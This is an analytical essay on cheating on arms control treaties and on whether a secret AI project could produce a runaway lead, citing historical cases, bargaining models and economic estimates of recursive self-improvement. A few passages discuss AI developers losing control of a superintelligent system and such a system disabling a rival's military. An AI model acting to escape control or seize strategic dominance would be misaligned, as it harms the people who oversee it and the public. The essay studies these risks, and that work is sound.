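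North Korea did the last part of the work openly. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and then said it had extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that they had been monitoring. Those rods probably supplied much of the plutonium for its early bombs. The secret work had given North Korea some plutonium and a start on enrichment, which later became a second source of bomb material. It still took almost four years after leaving the treaty to carry out its first test, so other countries had time to respond, which they did mainly with talks, sanctions and offers of aid.

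In June 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. Any government considering an attack must now take the risk of nuclear retaliation into account. It is harder to judge how much safer the weapons have made the country, since its artillery could already do great damage to Seoul. In 1994, when North Korea had at most one or two untested bombs, the United States considered bombing its plutonium plants but held back. The arsenal has also brought years of sanctions. Even so, for nearly two decades North Korea has kept what it gained by cheating, whereas Germany lost its gains in the war it started.

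Iraq was also a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s it ran a hidden enrichment programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Most estimates put it one to three years from a bomb by 1991. But its leader, Saddam Hussein, invaded Kuwait in August 1990, before he had a bomb to protect him. After an American-led coalition drove his army out, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found and dismantled the enrichment programme.

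Iraq also destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons soon after the war, according to Koch and colleagues, but it never fully accounted for them. Saddam let other governments believe he still had large stocks. An American-led survey later concluded that he valued such weapons mainly because of his rivalry with Iran, and that he planned to rebuild them once sanctions ended. Iraq's heaviest penalty came in 2003, more than a decade after it had given up most of the weapons, when the United States and Britain invaded and removed Saddam. Searchers found almost nothing.

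Iraq's failure is weak evidence that ordinary inspections work, because they had missed the nuclear programme for years. The programme ended because Saddam started a war over something else before he had any bombs. If he had waited until he had a few, the coalition might have hesitated to attack, although nobody can know.

### A few hidden bombs in a disarmed world

The economist Thomas Schelling examined a more extreme case in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962). He argued that countries that destroyed their nuclear weapons would still know how to build them, so a serious crisis could become a race to rearm. Disarmament would be stable only if a country could not gain much by starting first.

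The political scientist Charles Glaser drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998). When both sides have large arsenals, a few extra weapons on one side change little. In a world without nuclear weapons, he argued, even a small number would give a country a large advantage, so countries would have strong reasons to cheat or to rearm first. The country that got ahead might also attack before its rival's new weapons were ready.

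The table below illustrates the argument with invented numbers. A cheater uses ten hidden bombs in a surprise attack on a rival, and each bomb destroys one of the rival's warheads.

| Warheads the rival has kept | Warheads left after the attack | Share of the rival's force lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,990 | 0.25% |
| 200 | 190 | 5% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing to lose |

A rival with 20 warheads loses half of them but can still destroy ten cities, which should be enough to deter the attack. A rival with none can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the cheater can aim all ten bombs at cities or bases. Ten bombs could therefore decide a war in the last row, though they are nearly worthless in the first.

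The cheater's monopoly lasts until its rival builds its own bombs. If that takes six months, the rival has to withstand six months of threats and perhaps attacks on its factories. A country could shorten the wait by keeping trained staff and bomb material ready, but these preparations would also make cheating easier. This is one reason Perkovich and Acton emphasize enforcement so heavily.

The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 suggests that a small lead in bombs may be hard to use in peacetime. The United States had around a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, while the Soviet Union had none until August 1949. The Soviet Union still tightened its control of Eastern Europe in those years and began blockading West Berlin in 1948. But the bombs had mattered in war, when the United States dropped two on Japan, which could not retaliate in kind and surrendered within days. The advantage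 of a hidden arsenal might also depend on whether its owner is willing to use it.

### Why demanding agreements are more tempting to break

Political scientists have found the same pattern in agreements unrelated to nuclear weapons. States usually keep their treaties, even where nobody punishes violations, and some scholars concluded that most breaches come from vague wording, limited resources or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that this record is misleading because governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare relying on it to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that rarely rehearses can still play cleanly if it chooses easy music.

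They call a treaty deep if it requires states to do something very different from what they would have done without it. Their example is a pair of countries that both charge 100% tariffs and agree to cut them. Each would gain for a while by secretly raising its tariff again, but the other would then suspend the deal for some time. The treaty holds only if the cheater loses at least as much during the suspension as it gained from the breach. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the suspension has to last longer.

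In the model, a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut. No punishment, not even a permanent end to cooperation, can sustain a cut deeper than about 37%, because the model discounts future losses at an interest rate of 5%. If the cheater loses one unit in each period of suspension, losing cooperation forever is equivalent to losing 19 units today. A breach that gains it more than that is worth committing, whatever the other side threatens to withhold.

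The history of arms control partly supports this reasoning. Downs and colleagues note that SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty signed in 1979, would have allowed the two countries' nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%, so neither had much reason to cheat. By contrast, they describe the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. The evidence is less clear for the INF Treaty and START, which brought real cuts without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggest that these treaties may have been less demanding than they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have reduced its forces anyway.

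Versailles was far deeper than any of these treaties, and Germany had every reason to break it. The tariff model leaves out the danger that a country that cheats on an arms treaty may become too strong to punish. If a country raises its tariffs, others can still restrict its trade the following year. Britain and France could have stopped Hitler with little fighting in 1933, but by 1939 it took a world war.

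### When cheating paid

The successful violators were weak in the area the agreement covered. Germany had no tanks or military aircraft of its own, and North Korea had no bombs, so the first ones they acquired made a large difference. The Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads when it broke its treaties, and gained much less.

The secret work also kept its value. Pilots could pass on what they had learned, and plutonium lasts for thousands of years. Nitze, by contrast, could expect hidden Soviet missiles to become less reliable each year without flight tests.

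Both countries also finished before anyone stopped them, which Saddam failed to do. It helped that their rivals cared less about the outcome than they did. Koch and colleagues found this imbalance in three of their four cases. They examined only broken agreements, as they acknowledge, so their cases can't show how often similar conditions led to no cheating.

Germany and North Korea did not need to keep their violations secret until the end. A newspaper exposed the German programme six years before Hitler took power, and inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration 14 years before its first nuclear test. If nobody acts on a discovery, the chance of staying hidden no longer affects the cheater's reward, which is the full 100 units of the starting case.

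## The argument that a secret lead in AI would keep growing and become decisive

Germany and North Korea gained the most by cheating, but each needed years of open work after it stopped pretending to comply, which gave its rivals time to stop it. Some writers on AI think a covert AI project would not give rivals that time.

The idea is older than today's AI systems. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) set out to explain how controlling software as capable as a skilled human would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then considered an "intelligence explosion", an extreme case of recursive self-improvement in which progress speeds up enormously. They wrote that governments can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but "a covert intelligence explosion could allow a treaty violator to withstand later sanctions". In the formula for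 a cheater's reward, the advantage A would then have no obvious ceiling, and being discovered would do the cheater little harm once the project was far enough along.

This conclusion depends on five claims. Some are empirical claims that experiments and measurements could in principle settle. Others are strategic claims about what governments would do if they or a rival had a lead.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would make it false |
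|---|---|---|
| AI systems can do the research that improves AI | Empirical | People remain necessary for the hard parts |
| Each improvement makes the next one come sooner | Empirical | New ideas become harder to find faster than the AI improves |
| A small lead therefore widens | Empirical | Rivals copy or steal the leader's methods |
| A wide lead brings military and economic dominance | Partly empirical, partly strategic | Nuclear deterrence survives, or new weapons take too long to build |
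| A rival that kept the agreement can't catch up or intervene in time | Mostly strategic | The rival finds out early and acts |

### How a lead of months could become a lead of generations

Shulman and Armstrong doubted that drones and other automated weapons would upset the balance between leading militaries, since a country slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They expected AI's military effect to come from faster research. A state with a few months of sole access to advanced AI could use it to develop one technology after another, and a rival only months behind might end up many technological generations behind.

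Suppose a cheater needs 12 months to produce its first generation of improved AI, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before because better AI is doing the work. A rival follows the same path but starts three months later.

| Month | Generations the cheater has finished | Generations the rival has finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
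| 22.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 23.25 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 23.6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The rival stays three months behind, but the gap grows to four generations. If every generation took 12 months, the rival would never be more than one generation behind. A state that kept the agreement would do much worse. If it discovered the project after 18 months and only then began its own, it would finish its first generation in month 30.

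If each generation in the example kept taking half as long as the last, the cheater would finish an infinite number of them by month 24, so the halving must stop at some point. The argument depends on the halving continuing long enough to make the lead decisive, and only evidence about AI research can show whether it would.

The cheater also has to keep its lead. Shulman and Armstrong said much depends on whether a leader advances faster than its technology spreads to others. They cited the first tests by the first five nuclear powers, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union followed the United States after four years, even with extensive help from spies, and Britain took seven although it had taken part in the American project. Gaps this long would be enormous in an intelligence explosion.

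But AI methods may spread more easily than bomb-making methods. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that someone could explain the main algorithmic ideas behind a leading system "in a one-hour call". He also thought American laboratories were so badly protected that China could steal their trained systems. A covert project would presumably guard its work better, and a rival can't steal from a project it hasn't found. Still, a project that leaked as badly as the ones Aschenbrenner described would not keep its lead for long.

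### From a wide lead to dominance

Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Aschenbrenner expects it to bring billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

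Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was roughly the same size, but had a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast.

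The comparison is weaker for two nuclear powers, since Iraq had no bomb. Aschenbrenner responds that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Most of this requires hardware that a covert project would struggle to build in quantity. But he also suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves, for example by hacking into a rival's armed forces and shutting them down. That possibility matters most for a covert project because it involves the least visible activity.

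*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two degrees of advantage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but those adversaries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that protection and leave rivals at the state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly clearly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage as the term is used here. A cheater that achieved subnuclear dominance would gain a great deal, but its reward would be limited because it could not safely threaten a nuclear power's survival.

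A software lead alone may not be enough to produce a decisive economic lead. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that automated labour could raise growth to tens of percent a year. After a decade, an economy growing at 30% a year would be about ten times the size of one that started equal and grew at 3%. But building that lead takes years and a great many robots and chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic power to depend on how many AI chips a country has as well as on how capable its AI is. A hidden project with few chips would therefore gain little economically until it came into the open.

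Experts still dispute whether advanced AI would overturn the nuclear balance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) addresses whether it would do so or would mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. In the second case, a cheater would gain much less, since others would soon have the same weapons.

### Why an agreement might invite breakout

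Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a treaty on AI safety "fanciful". He argues that governments would agree to one only if they took AI seriously, but then they would also realise that falling months behind could mean staying behind forever.

Like Glaser, he thinks a secret build-up matters little between states with large nuclear arsenals but could be decisive in a disarmed world. He expects a limit on AI to resemble disarmament, because a violator "could gain a huge edge by secretly starting a crash program". He thinks rapid technological change makes even milder limits unstable, and cites the Washington naval treaty as an example.

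Hendrycks and colleagues share his doubts about halting development by agreement but draw a different conclusion. They call a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan", as quoted in the critical post *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*. They propose that states deter each other from any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

### Why large, rapid shifts in power make promises hard to keep

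In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) asks a related question, why states sometimes fight even when each knows the other's strength. War destroys some of what they are fighting over, so there is usually a settlement that would leave both better off. Powell argues that they fight anyway because no authority can make states keep their promises, and a state that expects to become much stronger will have good reason to break the promises it makes today.

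Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes the remaining 80, so fighting now is worth 40 to each. One state's chance of winning is about to rise to 95%. After that it could expect 76 from a war (95% of 80), so it won't accept less, and its rival can expect at most 24. If both care about the long run, the rival does better by fighting now for 40. The rising state would promise a larger share to avoid the war, but both know it would have no reason to keep the promise later.

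If the rising state's chance went up to only 60%, it could demand 48, and its rival would keep 52 and have no reason to fight. In general, if war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, a patient rival prefers to attack when the chance of winning shifts by more than d/(1 − d). At a loss of 20%, the threshold is 25 percentage points. If war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, no shift is large enough, because the threshold exceeds 100 points. This helps explain why nuclear weapons can keep the peace while power is shifting, and why a technology that might disarm a nuclear rival with little destruction would be so disruptive.

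Powell shows that an advantage in striking first has a similar effect. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, whichever attacks first wins it 60% of the time, and war destroys 10% of its value. Attacking first is then worth 54 to either state, so no division of the 100 can give both as much as they could expect from a surprise attack. A state that keeps negotiating also gives its rival the chance to attack first.

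A limit on AI would pose the same problem if starting first brought a large advantage. Each month that a government kept the agreement would give its rival another month to start a covert project. Powell's model leaves out secrecy because he assumes both sides know everything relevant. Secrecy could avert a preventive war by keeping the rival unaware of a project, but it could also cause one if a government wrongly suspected a hidden project.

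The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell discusses a model by James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that itself makes its owner stronger. They never fight if each concession shifts the balance only a little, because the weaker state can keep adjusting. Fighting can begin when a concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, produces a sudden jump, which in Powell's version has to be fairly large. If AI power grew gradually, rival governments might be able to renegotiate as they went along, whereas the case for a secret bid assumes a jump.

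### Why both the leader and the laggard might cheat

If AI research speeds itself up only above a certain level, the country that is ahead is closest to that level and could reach it with a smaller hidden project than any other country would need. It also has a lead to protect, and may suspect that its rival is using the pause to catch up.

The laggard may want the pause for that reason. While the leader pauses, each secret advance narrows the gap, and stolen methods could narrow it further. Aschenbrenner suggests that a country that stole an automated AI researcher might overtake its original developer by taking fewer precautions. A government that expects to lose an open race may see a covert project as its only chance of winning.

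Both the leader and the laggard could also see themselves as the declining state in Powell's example. A leader that expects to lose its advantage might want to use it soon, while a laggard with a working nuclear deterrent might fear that the leader's AI will make the deterrent useless. Aschenbrenner himself warns that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous" in the early period.

He nevertheless wants a coalition of democracies to get about two years ahead and then offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Powell's argument suggests that China would have reason not to believe this promise, because the coalition would no longer need its consent. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post at Political Violence at a Glance, calls such guarantees worthless once the rising state is dominant. China might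 still accept if it had no better option, but its chance to resist would come before the coalition won.

### The reply that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that, if so, a race would be disastrous even for the winner. Their paper is mainly about a large American project, but the argument also applies to a covert one.

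The first danger Katzke and Futerman discuss is war. A rival that saw the project as a threat to its survival might attack data centres and chip factories before it was finished, perhaps using only cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. The project could avoid attack if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not tell how far the project had got, or expected to win themselves. A cheater would be counting on concealment, which they think is unlikely to work because rivals can monitor energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Aschenbrenner's own forecast supports them to some extent, since he expects the largest training clusters to need 100 gigawatts of electricity. Whether a much smaller project could succeed is a separate empirical question.

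The project's makers might also lose control of the AI, even if no rival discovered the project. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the racers' assumptions increase the danger. If the AI could defeat the world's armies, losing control of it would be catastrophic. And if AI improved quickly enough to give one country a decisive advantage before others caught up, there would be little time to develop controls.

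The formula from the older agreements can include this risk. A cheater with an advantage of 1,000 and a 41% chance of staying hidden to the end had an expected reward of 380. If losing control counts as a loss of 5,000, a 10% chance of it lowers the expected reward to about 134, and a 20% chance turns it into an expected loss of about 111. These figures are invented, but they show that a large possible gain may not make cheating attractive when the possible loss is larger still.

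Finally, those in charge of a successful project could dominate their own country. Katzke and Futerman worry mainly about American democracy, while an authoritarian ruler might welcome more power at home. But the ruler would have to trust the few people running a secret project, any of whom might use the project to stage a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the 2 and the 0 in the reverse of the usual order, but the meaning is clear from the text.) In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did.

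Whether racing is worth more than restraint depends mostly on the payoff from racing alone. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 10q. Racing is worth q times the payoff from racing alone, plus (1 − q) for the case where both race. Varying the payoff from racing alone gives the following results.

| Payoff from racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to prefer restraint |
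|---|---|
| 2 (Katzke and Futerman's figure) | More than 11% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 9.9 | More than 91% |
| Above 10 | No level is enough |

Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. In the table, an agreement does remain possible at 9.9, but verification would have to be nearly perfect. If a government thinks a secret winner would get far more than 10, the game is different, and no amount of inspection would make that government want to hold back, although the threat of a response might. An article on AI agreements in War on the Rocks says that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

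Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much fear of the rival matters. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, it would hold back, even though its own risk of losing control would still be 10%.

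Whether the reply persuades a government depends on what that government believes about the danger, and those willing to cheat may be the least worried. Shulman and Armstrong expected the countries with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, to be more likely to take the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or increasing the hostility between them could make a disaster more likely. An agreement that left only one hidden project would remove some of the pressure to skimp on safety, but a cheater that suspected its rivals of cheating too would still feel it.

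## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

The argument that a secret lead in AI would keep growing depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner. AI systems now do a large share of the research work at leading American companies, but a technology can help improve itself without its progress speeding up. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Economists have a model that distinguishes self-improvement that speeds up from self-improvement that doesn't, and they have recently tried to estimate it with data on AI.

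### A model of AI that does its own research

The economist Charles Jones published the original model in 1995. In it, the pace of progress depends on how much research people do and on how far the technology has already advanced. Writers on AI replace the human researchers with AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips:

dA/dt = k(A·C)^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute, and dA/dt is how fast the software is improving. The constant k sets the overall pace. The amount of AI research labour is A times C, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

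The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the software's efficiency halves the percentage by which a team of fixed size improves it each month.

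Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β. Which effect is larger depends on r = λ/β, the returns to software research. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

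If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes time T, each later doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89T | 0.63T | 0.35T | about 6.3T |
| 1 | T | T | T | 10T |
| 0.7 | 1.35T | 3.3T | 14.5T | about 53T |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. If T is three months, they take 19 months when r is 1.2 and more than 13 years when r is 0.7. But the first three doublings take about 8 months in the faster case and 12.5 months in the slower one, so even the developers might not know for some time which case they are in.

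A lower λ also weakens the acceleration. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1.2, ten doublings take about 7.8T instead of 6.3T. The number of chips affects T but not r, so if λ is 1, each doubling would take ten times as long for a project with a tenth of the compute.

When r is above 1, the equation must fail at some point, like the example of AI generations that each take half as long as the last, because efficiency would become infinite (after about 9.2T when r is 1.2). A program that already runs at half of its maximum possible speed, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

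In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), disagree, pointing out that progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. They ask instead whether there will be a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or compute.

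### Estimates of r

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, uses a central value for r of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range allows very different outcomes. With λ at 1, ten doublings would take about 2.5T if r is 3.6 and about 18,000T if r is 0.4.

The range is wide because nobody has observed AI doing all the research, so economists have to infer r from years in which people did most of it. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is roughly that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues start from an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given result in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, falls to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. They treat research effort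 as tripling each year too, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown twofold to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The two growth rates are equal, so r is 1, which is on the boundary.

Other estimates of software progress would change this result considerably. In the table, research effort triples every year, and only the growth of software efficiency varies, based on estimates the economists collected.

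| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate used above | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Some new methods may help only developers who can also train bigger models. Companies were increasing their training compute four- to fivefold each year while researchers collected this evidence, so the estimates may overstate how much progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. But developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for other methods, and nobody knows how many they would have found.

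### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

The equation counts only the work of researchers, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas by training models. If more careful thinking lets them get by with fewer or smaller experiments, a growing AI workforce can keep making progress on the same chips. If it doesn't, most of the new AI researchers will be waiting for chips.

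Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. Researchers and compute can replace each other fairly easily when σ is above 1, but each is of little use without the other when σ is below 1. Their conditions for explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips, in terms of r, are as follows.

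| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1 divided by the share of research effort that comes from labour |
| Below 1 | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find as the software improves |

If σ is 1 and labour accounts for two thirds of research effort, r has to exceed 1.5. The condition in the last row is much harder to meet. If ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

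Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. Companies that could easily replace researchers with compute should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

In the baseline model, the companies' compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% by which wages rose relative to the price of compute. This gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) of 2.58, well above 1, so an intelligence explosion remains possible.

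Whitfill and Wu then tried a different model, in which useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models of the day. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with more researchers. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would produce no extra progress.

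It is hard to say which version is right. The baseline has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. Whitfill and Wu ran several further checks, such as leaving out 2024, when AI may already have been doing some of the research, and each version's result held.

The data are also weak. The staff figures include salespeople and managers, and Whitfill and Wu filled in many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Lacking direct figures for research compute, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10%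 to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the two splits are very different. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor everywhere, σ would be unaffected. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu say the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

Whitfill and Wu are also among the authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

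### What AI companies reported in 2026

The equation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research, and the evidence on that comes mostly from the companies themselves. In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its AI model, Claude, does. Anthropic rated the work from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 4, "leads", the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26% of the work at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February.

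More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that it used AI systems to evaluate work done by AI. The 26% figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, which may be very different from how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, another judgement that outsiders cannot easily check.

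OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to OpenAI's figures, its agents did less than its human staff before June, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every eight hours of human work. The median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than $7,000 worth, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

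An agent's workday measures running time, so three agent workdays may achieve much less than three days of a researcher's work. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's supply of compute had grown too, as 龙 notes in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI therefore did not credit the whole increase to the agents. It also said that its figures were fairly easy to collect but might be hard to interpret.

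The agents mostly wrote code, started training runs, found faults and analysed results. High-level planning, such as choosing what to work on or when to abandon a project, made up only a small part of their output. Anthropic reported a similar limit in June, when it said that Claude was writing 80% of its code but that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

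Suppose a piece of work takes ten hours, eight for writing code and two for reviewing it. If AI cut the writing time to nothing, the work would still take two hours, so it could never get more than five times faster. More AI programmers would not change this limit, but an AI that could also do half the reviewing would raise it to ten times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model from October, includes both of these effects, with better software increasing the AI research each unit of compute can do and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. How fast that share shrinks matters a great deal when the tasks depend on one another. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it cannot settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

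Claude may be improving at some of the tasks that now slow people down. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues report more mixed results from tests of AI on research problems. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of software run better, but they do badly at complicated debugging.

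### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues combined this evidence into a rough test. The simple equation assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the amount of research. They replaced that assumption with two measurable steps: how much more capable the AI becomes when its software improves, and how much more research gets done when the AI is more capable.

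They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many AI tests. Based on past data, each 1% improvement in software efficiency appears to raise the index by about 0.065 points. With r at 1, a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra index point to raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 0.065).

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

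Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

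The fourfold figure is a self-reported estimate, and the economists think it is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the overall gain in research, because research also needs compute.

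The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then be enough, but the gains in METR's survey would not. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means total research effort has been growing much faster than three times a year, r is lower. If effort grew tenfold a year and efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 32%.

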